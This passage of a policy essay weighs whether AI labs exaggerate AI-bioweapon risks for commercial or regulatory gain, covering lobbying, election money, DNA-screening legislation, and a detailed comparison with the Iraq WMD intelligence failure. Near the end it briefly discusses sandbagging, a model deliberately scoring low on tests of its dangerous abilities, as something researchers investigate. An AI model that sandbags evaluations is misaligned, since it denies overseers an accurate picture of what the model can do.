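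The risk of biological weapons is one of the strongest arguments for restricting open models, because a developer can't recall a released model if it turns out to help people make such weapons. If any biological warning deserves suspicion on commercial grounds, it is one that a closed-model company uses to argue for such restrictions. Amodei denies ever having advocated a ban on open models.

### Publicity, and what alarm costs

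Labs can also gain publicity from alarm. If a lab warns that its model knows as much virology as a specialist, investors and drug companies have reason to think the model may be good at useful biology too. This benefit goes mainly to the lab that gives the warning. A law that protects large companies, however, protects all of them, including those that kept quiet, so each has a reason to let another lab raise the alarm. On commercial grounds alone, we should therefore expect labs to be keener to use alarming claims for publicity than for lobbying.

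Either kind of alarm can also hurt the lab. If a lab has written that its product might help someone build a weapon, it can't easily tell a court later that nobody could have foreseen it. Filters that block dangerous questions also block some questions from legitimate biologists, who may switch to another company's product. Politicians may turn hostile, as Sacks did. Or they may believe the warning and suddenly restrict the lab's products, as with the June 2026 directive against Anthropic.

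That last cost could easily exceed the gain from burdening small rivals. A company with revenue of $65 billion would lose about $5.4 billion if the government stopped its sales for a month. If its warnings raised the chance of such a stop by one percentage point, the expected loss would be about $54 million, more than two and a half times its yearly compliance cost in the example. Executives may misjudge such risks, or expect enough influence over the rules to avoid them.

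A law could also benefit labs by protecting them from lawsuits. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, proposed giving developers a defence against some lawsuits if a private body had certified their models. A lab that raised an alarm and then got this protection would have benefited from the alarm. However, the bill's main promoter was Fathom, a non-profit, and certification was to be voluntary, so the bill had no size threshold.

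### What the companies did about actual laws

The request that best fits Stigler's theory came in May 2023, when Altman asked a Senate committee for a new agency to license AI systems above a certain level of ability. Licensing controls who can enter a market, and Stigler thought every powerful industry would seek that favour. Altman also told the senators that the rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source projects. By May 2025 he had changed his position, and told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership.

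The table shows how the three labs, Meta and Andreessen's firm a16z responded to five measures. Laws often define the largest models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The number 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros.

| Measure | Threshold | Biological provision | Support | Opposition, or efforts to loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Strictest duties for general models above 10^25 operations | Its code of practice covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code | OpenAI lobbied on a draft of the act; Meta refused to sign the code |
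| California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Weapons that cause mass casualties, including biological ones | Anthropic, hesitantly, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, a16z |
| California SB 53, 2025 | More than 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Expert-level help in making or releasing such weapons | Anthropic; Meta called it a positive step | OpenAI asked for another way to comply; a16z criticised it |
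| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Final version close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version | a16z |
| Ten-year ban on state AI rules, rejected by the US Senate in 2025 | None | None | a16z, Google, Meta | Anthropic |

In 2023, the year leading AI executives warned of extinction, *Time* obtained documents showing that OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high-risk" by default. The final act largely followed its wishes on that point. OpenAI was asking for a lighter law in Europe while Altman was asking for licences in Washington. This fits poorly with the claim that the company was simply using fear to obtain regulation, but also with OpenAI's own warnings, because a company worried about its product might be expected to ask for strong rules everywhere.

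SB 1047 was the most demanding of the American measures, so a lab that wanted a costly law had good reason to support it. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic first asked Senator Wiener to weaken it, in particular by removing the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm had happened. In August 2024, after he had made many of the changes, Anthropic wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain. A company that wanted regulation to burden its rivals would probably not have asked for a weaker bill, unless it feared the burden on itself.

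SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, a tiny sum for these companies. OpenAI asked Newsom to count companies as compliant if they had already signed the European code or made a similar agreement with the federal government. A16z's head of government affairs acknowledged that the law took some account of start-ups, but said it could still squeeze them out and entrench the biggest companies. The law's exemption for smaller developers makes that danger much smaller, though it may still matter to companies just above the threshold.

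Federal pre-emption means that a national law or ban overrides state laws. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft supported a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules. In March 2025, OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before the states. Amodei called the ban too blunt in a *New York Times* article and proposed a national transparency standard instead. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. A company can also want a single national rule for convenience, whether or not that rule hurts anyone else.

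The record to the end of 2025 therefore doesn't support the claim that the labs as a group used alarm to win regulation. Most opposed or tried to soften the strictest American bill while their staff kept publishing warnings about biology. The claim is more plausible for Anthropic, which supported more of these laws than its competitors did. But the laws it most clearly supported exempted small companies, and none of the five measures banned open-weight models. None was chiefly about biology. The laws that mentioned biological weapons listed them with other dangers, such as cyberattacks, so the biological warnings can't have been the only reason for those laws.

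### Election money

The companies and their investors also pay for political campaigns. In August 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a16z and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a group of political action committees with more than $100 million to spend. The group favours a single national framework and opposes stricter state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and who had also introduced a bill on screening synthetic DNA in January 2025.

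In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more AI safeguards. By then, Leading the Future had announced raising $125 million, about six times as much. Meta set up its own committees, and the *New York Times* reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. In these early figures, the companies' money was on both sides, but far more of it opposed state safety laws than supported them. Brockman's gift was personal, and OpenAI said it would not set up a political action committee itself.

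Anthropic's critics can reasonably say that $20 million spent on elections is an investment like any other. The same is true of the larger sums on the other side, because Leading the Future's donors would save money if the states passed no strict laws, whatever the risk from biological weapons.

### The letter about synthetic DNA

On 4 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Meta's chief AI officer, signed an open letter to Congress. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) gives the full text. The foundation, a conservative-leaning think tank, organised the letter with the Institute for Progress. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology counted 69 signatories in its newsletter that week (NSCEB, 2026), and more signed afterwards.

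The letter asks Congress to require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA, and manufacturers of the machines that produce them, to check each order for dangerous sequences and confirm that the customer is legitimate. It also asks that sellers be required to keep records, so that investigators can trace dangerous material that gets past these checks. The letter does not ask Congress to impose any requirements on AI developers.

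It is fairly restrained about the threat. It claims that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about difficult laboratory procedures in their own fields. But it calls the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed", and says only that there is "a real possibility" that knowledge barriers will erode. It also says the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI.

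Press coverage of the letter was less restrained. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, reported it under a headline in which the executives warned that AI "is making it too easy" to create biological weapons. Semafor's short item reported that they had called for laws "to prevent AI being used to create bioweapons", but left out the mixed evidence and the fact that the proposed duties fell on DNA companies. A reader who saw only these reports would think the labs had made a stronger claim than they did and had asked for a different law. Some of the exaggeration that critics blame on the labs comes from press coverage.

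The signatories include people who seldom agree with the labs. Sayash Kapoor co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI. Aviya Skowron works for EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models. Drew Endy is the Stanford biologist who thinks today's chatbots have had a limited effect. Their signatures make it hard to see the letter as an attack on open-weight AI. They also make the letter weaker evidence that everyone who signed was alarmed about chatbots, since a person could support it for reasons biologists gave twenty years ago.

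### Whom the bill would bind

The letter praised efforts already under way in Congress. The best known was a bill that Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced in January. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to write rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the equipment for making it, to people in the United States. The rules would cover companies that develop AI models only if they also sell such products.

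Sellers would have to screen customers and check orders against an official list of dangerous sequences, and auditors would test sellers at random with simulated suspicious orders. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000 in damages, and an individual up to $500,000. The Secretary would have to exempt clearly harmless products from customer screening, allow sellers to offer faster reviews to established universities, and help sellers who ask for advice on ambiguous orders. The bill has no exemption for small sellers. The letter had asked for a duty to keep records of orders, but the version that the senators introduced does not explicitly include one.

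The DNA companies would pay first, and would probably pass some of the expense on to laboratories through higher prices and delays. Taxpayers would pay for the audits and standards. AI labs would pay almost nothing, unless they bought a lot of DNA themselves.

Some of the companies that would bear the bill's costs have endorsed it, including Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton. Gammack, the head of Ansa Biotechnologies, explains why in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an article for The Scientist. He says that screening is expensive, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, and that competitors who skip it may win the business. He wants "a level playing field". *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* makes the similar point that as synthesis gets cheaper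 and labour more expensive, companies that screen find it harder to match the prices of those that don't.

In Salop and Scheffman's terms, these companies want to raise their rivals' costs, though only to the level they already pay. They also had reasons to take part in the debate long before anyone worried about chatbots. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* traces the industry's interest back about twenty years and says companies worked on screening partly to make sure any government requirements would be sensible.

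People disagree about whether the bill would also protect the biggest DNA sellers. In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) argue that it probably would not. About four companies control much of the market for bulk DNA, but dozens of smaller ones compete by making long or difficult sequences, for which screening is a small part of the cost. Free screening software exists, although skilled staff must still examine the orders it flags. Many sellers already screen because their customers receive federal research money. Nearly all the DNA sellers and scientists Hovde and colleagues interviewed said the largest cost came from not knowing how much screening was enough, and a clear standard could reduce that cost.

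Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also support screening, but warn that larger companies can comply more easily and so "stand to benefit" from the rules. They recommend public technical standards and a competitive market in outside screening services, so that small sellers don't have to build their own systems.

Hovde and colleagues have an interest in the bill too. Two of them work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which endorsed it, according to Rocco's *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*. The organization's president, Brad Carson, also helped found Public First, the group behind the committee that received Anthropic's $20 million. Their paper also supplies an argument for the other side, because it recommends mandatory screening partly to strengthen American sellers against cheaper Chinese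 ones, only one of which had declared that it met the American government's voluntary standard. Stigler regarded tariffs as a way of controlling entry, and a safety rule that keeps out foreign competitors can work like a tariff. Mandatory screening may still be a good safety rule. Experts estimate that about a fifth of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened, according to the same paper, and a buyer with bad intentions would look for sellers that don't screen.

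The paper also cites a British analysis that found mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Much of that benefit comes from making man-made outbreaks less likely, so the result depends on how likely they would be without screening. The ratio won't convince someone who thinks the labs and the biosecurity profession have exaggerated the danger.

### Capture, or somebody else's bill?

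For AI labs, the screening bill fits the capture theory badly. It would not keep any new AI company out of the market or raise any open-weight developer's costs. The theory even suggests that labs should dislike the bill, because companies that hope to sell AI to biologists should want synthetic DNA to be cheap and quick to order, just as Stigler's butter producers wanted people to eat more bread.

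A better commercial explanation is that if Congress treats DNA sellers as the place to stop a biological attack, it may see less need to regulate the models, and the labs get credit for public spirit while giving up almost nothing. But biosecurity specialists supported such a policy before the labs did. They have long favoured checks at the point where a design on a computer becomes physical material, and a check there works whether the buyer relied on a chatbot, a textbook or a doctorate in virology. By the summer of 2026, the heads of the three labs were also proposing rules for AI itself, so they were not only asking for another industry to be regulated.

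The executives gave up little by signing the letter, so it is poor evidence about what they believe. An executive would have signed it whether he was terrified of biological attacks or thought the subject was overblown and saw some easy goodwill. A request for an expensive requirement on their own models would be better evidence.

Five months later, the letter had not led to a binding law either. On 12 November 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* listed the Senate bill and a House counterpart, H.R. 10197, as still pending. The initiative, whose president signed the letter, wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) shows that the House bill was introduced on 31 August and referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Both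 bills will lapse if they don't pass before the next Congress meets in January 2027.

A weaker bill, H.R. 3029, has gone further. It would have the government help develop technical standards for screening, and it moved from the House to the Senate on 21 July, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025). The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* recommends the bill as a way to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation", since the standards would be voluntary.

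On 5 November the White House acted on its own, issuing a policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA and DNA-making machines only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It carries out an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025, more than a year before the labs' letter, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that it arrived 15 months late. The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories or individuals, so a seller that serves only them still has no federal duty to screen.

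## What went wrong with the Iraq weapons claims, and does the comparison fit?

An exaggerated warning can lead a government to do far more harm than passing an unnecessary law. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies reported with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found none. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members, according to Peter Bergen of the think tank New America in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the West Point military academy.

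The Iraq case shows that a frightening claim about biological weapons can be false even when it comes from experts, rests on secret evidence and has the backing of several governments. That lends some support to people who suspect AI companies of exaggerating. Whether the comparison goes further depends on how the mistake about Iraq happened.

### What the agencies claimed

The claims appeared in a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgment of the American intelligence agencies. The agencies wrote that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them, probably had between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agents, and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

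After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country. Its final report, which Charles Duelfer delivered in 2004, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons soon after the 1991 Gulf War and had not tried to restart its nuclear programme. The group found no mobile biological weapons plants. Two captured trailers that the CIA had publicly called probable biological plants were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The group did think that Saddam Hussein hoped to make chemical weapons again once sanctions ended, so the agencies had been more accurate about his intentions than about the weapons he had.

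United Nations inspectors had reached some of the right answers before the war. They returned to Iraq in November 2002, and by the end of February 2003 Hans Blix's team had carried out more than 550 inspections. On 7 March Blix told the Security Council that his team had found no evidence of mobile biological weapons plants, but that Iraq had not accounted for some of its old stocks. He said he needed months to finish. The same day Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

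The Senate Intelligence Committee spent a year investigating what had gone wrong. Its staff interviewed more than 200 people, and all nine Republicans and eight Democrats approved the report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*. The committee found that the main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting" (quoted in Kerr 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). President Bush also appointed a commission under Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a judge. Its *Case Study* (2005) traces how each claim got into the estimate.

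### A hundred reports from one man

Almost all the agencies' information about the mobile plants came from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service, which journalists later identified as Germany's, questioned him and passed the results to a branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. That branch sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The foreign service would not let Americans question him.

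The Pentagon branch did not try to vet him. Its officials saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought analysts should judge the source. The analysts mostly judged whether his descriptions made technical sense, which they did. The estimate therefore described him as a defector the agencies deemed "credible", which most readers would have taken to mean reliable.

Three other people seemed to support the story, with one report each. The drafters attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources", so readers could not tell how much it depended on one man. The Pentagon had labelled one of the three a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, so analysts kept using it. Another took back his account in October 2003.

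In the autumn of 2002 a CIA division chief had lunch with a representative of the foreign intelligence service, who told him that Curveball had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be making things up. The division chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence. In December one of his colleagues argued at a heated meeting that the CIA should not rely on Curveball. An analyst replied that his information was detailed, accurate and confirmed by another source, and her view prevailed. Few officials knew both that Curveball was a doubtful source and how much of the case depended on him, and those who did know did not warn the politicians.

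The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004. He had described trucks passing through a site where satellite pictures showed a six-foot wall, and he couldn't explain the contradiction. He also claimed he was present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers, but travel records showed he was out of the country at the time. The CIA thought he had invented the story to win permanent asylum. It withdrew his reports in May 2004, 14 months after the invasion.

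### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear claim depended mainly on Iraq's attempt to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The agencies learned of the attempt in 2001 and obtained samples from a shipment. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought Iraq more likely wanted them for small rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Department of Energy.

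Careful checking could have settled this question. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The army's rocket analysts, whose opinion had reassured the CIA, told the commission that they hadn't known those dimensions. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket on which Iraq's was modelled. The agency turned him down because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

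The estimate recorded the dissent but made it easy to overlook. It said that "most agencies" believed the nuclear claim, a count that gave every agency equal weight. A senior official complained that the FBI had the same vote as the Department of Energy.

The Department of Energy also weakened its own case by agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It rejected the tubes as evidence but relied on other signs that were even thinner. One was a report that Iraq was seeking uranium in Niger, which was based on crude forgeries. A forged document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. An analyst at the department admitted to the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding the programme. Only the State Department's bureau dissented from the nuclear claim as a whole.

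### Guesses built on guesses

Curveball's reports about biological weapons also affected the chemical estimate. A senior analyst recalled that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq had few chemical weapons until the reports of mobile plants changed their minds. If Iraq was hiding one kind of weapon, they reasoned, it was probably hiding the other. The commission called this "layering", meaning that analysts built one judgment on another without carrying the doubts forward.

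Analysts also saw more truck activity at Iraqi ammunition depots in satellite pictures from 2002. They inferred that the trucks were moving chemical weapons and, from this, that Iraq had recently made more. They did not know that the satellites had begun photographing suspected weapons sites more than twice as often. Much of the apparent increase in activity may have come from having more pictures.

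Suppose a conclusion needs four things to be true, and an analyst thinks each is 80 per cent likely if the ones before it are true. The conclusion is then only about 41 per cent likely. But if each new report treats the previous step as settled, the claim in each report will look 80 per cent likely to readers.

### How the doubts disappeared

The drafters admitted that the agencies knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the 1991 war, but only on page 13, after stating twice that Iraq was rebuilding it. Officials had started work on a public paper for the White House in May 2002, months before anyone drafted the secret estimate. When they tried to make the two texts consistent, they dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the summary. Headlines in the president's daily briefings were sometimes more alarming than the articles beneath them, and several articles based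 on one source could look like confirmation.

Colin Powell, the secretary of state, spent days trying to remove weak material from the speech he gave to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. Nobody told him about the doubts over Curveball, or that another of his sources was a known fabricator. A Pentagon official who knew about the fabricator attended the preparatory meetings but did not realise that the speech relied on that source. Powell assured the council that he was presenting facts based on solid intelligence. He described the mobile plants and held up a small vial to show how little anthrax could cause panic. A biosecurity specialist used a similar prop in 2023, when he took test tubes to the White House to make a point about chatbots.

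Powell acknowledged a disagreement about the tubes, saying that most American experts thought they were for centrifuges, while other experts and the Iraqis themselves said they were for rockets. He did not say that the "other experts" included the American government's own nuclear specialists.

Two British inquiries found a similar problem. Lord Butler's review found in 2004 that the government's published dossier had given readers the impression that the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry concluded in 2016 that the government had presented the threat with a certainty that was not justified.

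### Why finding nothing reassured nobody

The analysts had good reasons to distrust Iraq. Before the 1991 war, American intelligence agencies thought it might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents. Iraq later admitted to making 30,165 litres and to filling 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with them. The agencies had also expected Iraq to need most of the 1990s to build a nuclear weapon, but discovered after the war that its scientists were much further ahead. Iraq had hidden these programmes well and kept deceiving inspectors until 1995.

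The analysts were determined not to be fooled again. When they saw no sign of a weapon, they took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding it. A CIA memorandum on the mobile plants said that "years of fruitless searches" by inspectors "indicate they are well hidden". Analysts suggested that the wall at Curveball's site was temporary and meant to deceive satellites. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, they called this a cover story. The commission wrote that by then their hypothesis "literally could not be disproved".

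It was fair to suspect concealment, given Iraq's record. But if analysts would expect to find nothing whether the plants were hidden or did not exist, an empty site is not evidence either way, so they could not count it as a sign of hidden plants. The approaching war made this worse. American soldiers would have to face whatever weapons Iraq had, so analysts leaned towards the worst case. That may be a sensible way to decide what protective equipment soldiers need, but the drafters didn't tell their readers they were doing it.

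### Lies or mistakes?

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued that the agencies made an honest mistake. He thought better methods would have made them less certain but would probably not have led them to the truth, because Saddam's behaviour made little sense unless he had something to hide. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that he had weapons. Jervis pointed out that the White House pressed the CIA hardest on whether Iraq was working with al-Qaeda, and the agency largely resisted that pressure.

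The commission reached a similar conclusion. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgment, and all the analysts it interviewed said the same. Their denials are weak evidence on their own, because an analyst who said otherwise would be admitting misconduct. One senior intelligence officer described a "zeitgeist" in which war seemed inevitable. After the war, two analysts who pushed the CIA to correct its mistakes had to leave their unit. But such pressure to conform was not unique to Iraq. In a 2004 survey, 17 per cent of analysts in the CIA's weapons unit said that some managers made it hard to publish opposing views, compared with 23 per cent across the agency's whole analytical branch.

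The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) noted that the agencies' judgments hardened in the October 2002 estimate, and said this "suggests, but does not prove" that policymakers had influenced them. The argument is weaker for biological weapons than for the others, because the agencies began raising their estimate of the biological threat in 2000, when Curveball's reports arrived and Bill Clinton was still president.

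Chaim Kaufmann, another political scientist, blamed the politicians. In a 2004 article in *International Security*, he accused the Bush administration of threat inflation, a term he defined more strictly than usual. He looked for claims that went beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible, worst-case assumptions on one unrelated question after another, double standards in judging evidence, and circular reasoning. For example, officials had treated Saddam's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

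Kaufmann mainly asked why public debate had failed to correct such claims. He noted that the White House controlled the secret evidence and could release the parts that helped its case. Presidents also have special authority in foreign policy, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 neither the press nor the opposition challenged President Bush very hard. *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, by the historian John Prados, draws on declassified papers to argue that the effort to sell the war started before the agencies reached their conclusions. Work on the public paper for the White House began early, which fits his account.

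The first Senate inquiry had put off examining the politicians' conduct, and the Robb-Silberman commission had no authority to examine how they used the intelligence. In June 2008 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated* compared their speeches with the intelligence. It found that several specific claims about Iraqi weapons were not supported by what the agencies knew at the time, according to Arms Control Today's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*. The committee's Democratic chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said in a statement reproduced by the Government Publishing Office that the administration "repeatedly presented intelligence as fact" when it was unsubstantiated, contradicted or even non-existent.

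Unlike the 2004 report, this one split the committee, by ten votes to five. The conservative blog Power Line objected that the majority had itself found most of the administration's claims substantiated. It also said that leading Democrats who had seen the same intelligence, including Rockefeller, had made similar claims before the war.

Jervis and Kaufmann can both be largely right, because they were writing about different people. The analysts believed Iraq had the weapons. Politicians who favoured war repeated that belief without most of the doubts, and added a partnership with al-Qaeda that the analysts did not endorse. Many of the politicians were probably sincere about the weapons too, though they could still have overstated the evidence. Dick Cheney, the vice-president, was worried enough to travel with a full biohazard suit, according to Bergen. No inquiry could establish from documents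 alone whether any official went further and claimed more danger than he believed in, which would make it strategic alarm.

### How closely the AI case resembles Iraq

The table compares the two cases on the points that decide how far the public should trust a warning.

| Question | Iraq, 2002–03 | AI and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the evidence? | Intelligence agencies, mostly in secret | Labs hold their internal tests and users' records, but the public can use released models |
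| Can outsiders test it? | UN inspectors could, for less than four months | Researchers can run trials on released models, but seldom on versions without safeguards |
| What action do the people warning want? | An invasion | Mostly DNA screening, published safety plans and testing |
| Can anyone undo it? | No | Legislators can repeal most such rules |
| Who may gain from alarm? | Officials who wanted a war, exiles, a defector seeking asylum | Labs that want publicity or favourable rules, and researchers who need funding |

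The claims also differ in kind. The Iraq claim was that biological weapons existed, and after the invasion a team could go and look for them. The labs' claim is about what people could do with a chatbot's help, now or in a few years, and no search can settle that. A year without an attack wouldn't settle it either, because we should expect that whether the yearly chance of an attack is zero or one in a hundred. Researchers can, however, test parts of the labs' claim by experiment, which was never possible with Iraq's arsenal. They can run a trial with a control group, and a second team can repeat it.

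The resemblance is closest where a lab describes evidence that nobody else can see. When Anthropic disclosed its five cases of users who had hidden their countries, outside scientists had to argue from the company's account. A lab, like an intelligence agency, can have a good reason for secrecy, since publishing a dangerous answer might help an attacker. But a lab's product is public, so private groups can test it, whereas none could have inspected Iraq. Bergen mentions a study in which the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism put questions about such weapons to 27 AI models.

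The inspectors' experience shows the risk of relying too much on outside tests. Blix and ElBaradei had access, and their evidence on the tubes and the mobile plants supported the correct conclusions, but governments that had already made up their minds did not wait for them to finish.

### What a warning can justify

Justifying a war takes much stronger evidence than justifying a rule about screening DNA orders. Suppose such a rule costs $100 million a year and is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by one in 10,000. Someone who thinks the labs exaggerate the danger tenfold might still support it. The same person could reasonably oppose a ban on open-weight models, which would cost far more and would have no exemption that people could easily get by filling in a form.

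The journalist Ron Suskind reported that after the 2001 attacks Cheney wanted to respond to even a one per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. Warnings about AI and biology also concern unlikely events that could kill enormous numbers of people. It makes sense to take a small chance of such harm seriously, but if we treat it as a certainty, we can't weigh it against the harm done by the response, which in Iraq was also very large.

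Waiting also has different consequences in the two cases. In March 2003 the inspectors were already in Iraq, and a few more months of their work would have done little harm compared with a war. Releasing an open-weight model, however, can't be reversed. A mistaken delay deprives the developer of sales and its users of some useful work, but releasing a model that later proves dangerous may do more harm. This is a real argument for caution about such releases, though it depends on evidence that the model would help an attacker, and the labs that keep their own models closed have a commercial reason to favor it.

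### The same mistakes in the AI debate

Layering is easy to find in arguments about AI. A model scores higher than specialists on a test of difficult questions about laboratory work. Someone may infer from this that a novice with the model could do the work, then that the novice could produce a weapon, and then that one of the many people who would like to kill strangers will do so. The evidence for the first step is much better than for the rest. A person who cites the test score as proof of the last step is reasoning as the chemical analysts did in 2002.

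One source can also look like many when its claims are repeated. The claim in the executives' June 2026 letter that AI outperforms virologists closely matches the result of one set of questions, the Virology Capabilities Test, which researchers published in 2025. The test may be sound, but ten articles that repeat its result are still one piece of evidence, as a hundred reports from Curveball were.

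Labs have stated their worst-case assumptions more openly than the estimate did. When Anthropic placed stricter safeguards on a model in May 2025, it said it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but could no longer rule this out. Headline writers may leave out that qualification, as some left out those in the DNA letter, but unlike in 2002, anyone can read the original statement.

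Some AI researchers worry that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of its dangerous abilities, which they call sandbagging. This is worth investigating, and there are ways to look for it. But if researchers take a high score as evidence that a model is dangerous and a low score as evidence that it is hiding something, no result could reassure them, and they repeat the CIA's mistake with Iraq's explanation of the tubes. A critic who dismisses every alarming result as advertising makes the same mistake, because no result could convince them of a danger.

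The tubes also show why it matters which experts disagree. A specialist in machine learning may know a lot about a model but little about growing a virus or how terrorists choose their weapons. In May 2026, Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin wrote in CTC Sentinel that there was limited evidence that AI fundamentally changes the nature of terrorism, although language models can make some terrorist activities easier. On those questions, the views of people with first-hand knowledge of terrorism or laboratory work should count for more than those of a larger number of AI researchers.

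The intelligence agencies overestimated Iraq's weapons in 2002 partly because they had underestimated them in 1990, when the true quantity of biological agents was at least 30 times their estimate. Sceptics who were right to doubt warnings about the chatbots of 2023, or who remember the missing Iraqi weapons, could overcorrect in the opposite direction and dismiss a later warning that is true.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

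Bergen has written about al-Qaeda for decades and devotes much of his article to exaggerated fears of terrorists with such weapons. Terrorists have had little success with them, but he thinks AI has changed the situation. He writes that the new danger "feels like a dystopian reality rather than politicized hype" because "AI industry leaders, not politicians" are raising the alarm.

This argument has some merit. Companies usually play down the dangers of what they sell. Tobacco companies spent decades denying that cigarettes cause cancer, and one that had admitted it unprompted would have been very persuasive. The heads of AI companies also have access to models and test results that politicians lack.

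But a tobacco company had nothing to gain from saying that its product was deadly, whereas an AI company may gain customers or favourable rules from warning about its own. Bergen rules out a political motive for exaggerating but doesn't discuss these commercial ones.

He also overlooks that the belief in Iraqi biological weapons came from professional analysts, not politicians. Politicians left out the doubts, but as far as the inquiries could tell, the analysts meant what they wrote. They were wrong because they trusted a bad source that agreed with what they already thought. An AI executive could trust an impressive test result for the same reason, and his knowledge of AI would not protect him from a mistake about biology.

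Bergen himself drops a qualification when he quotes the June letter. He presents its sentence about virologists as a warning from Altman and the head of Google DeepMind, but he leaves out that the letter calls the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed". A reader of his article would think the executives were surer than they said they were.

A stronger reason to expect a different outcome is that the labs can't act on their own warnings. In 2003 the people who warned about Iraq's weapons also controlled the secret evidence and commanded the army. A lab has to persuade legislators and officials, and in 2025 the White House was openly hostile to Anthropic's requests. Suspicious officials are a useful check on a company that exaggerates, provided they have their own evidence. Without it, they can only believe the labs or ignore them.

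## How have earlier warnings of biological attack turned out?

Officials and experts have warned of biological attacks by terrorists since the 1990s, and so far they have mostly been wrong. But governments have also missed real dangers, including the largest secret biological weapons programme in history. Officials tended to overestimate terrorist groups and underestimate states and trained insiders.

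### The attack forecast for 2013

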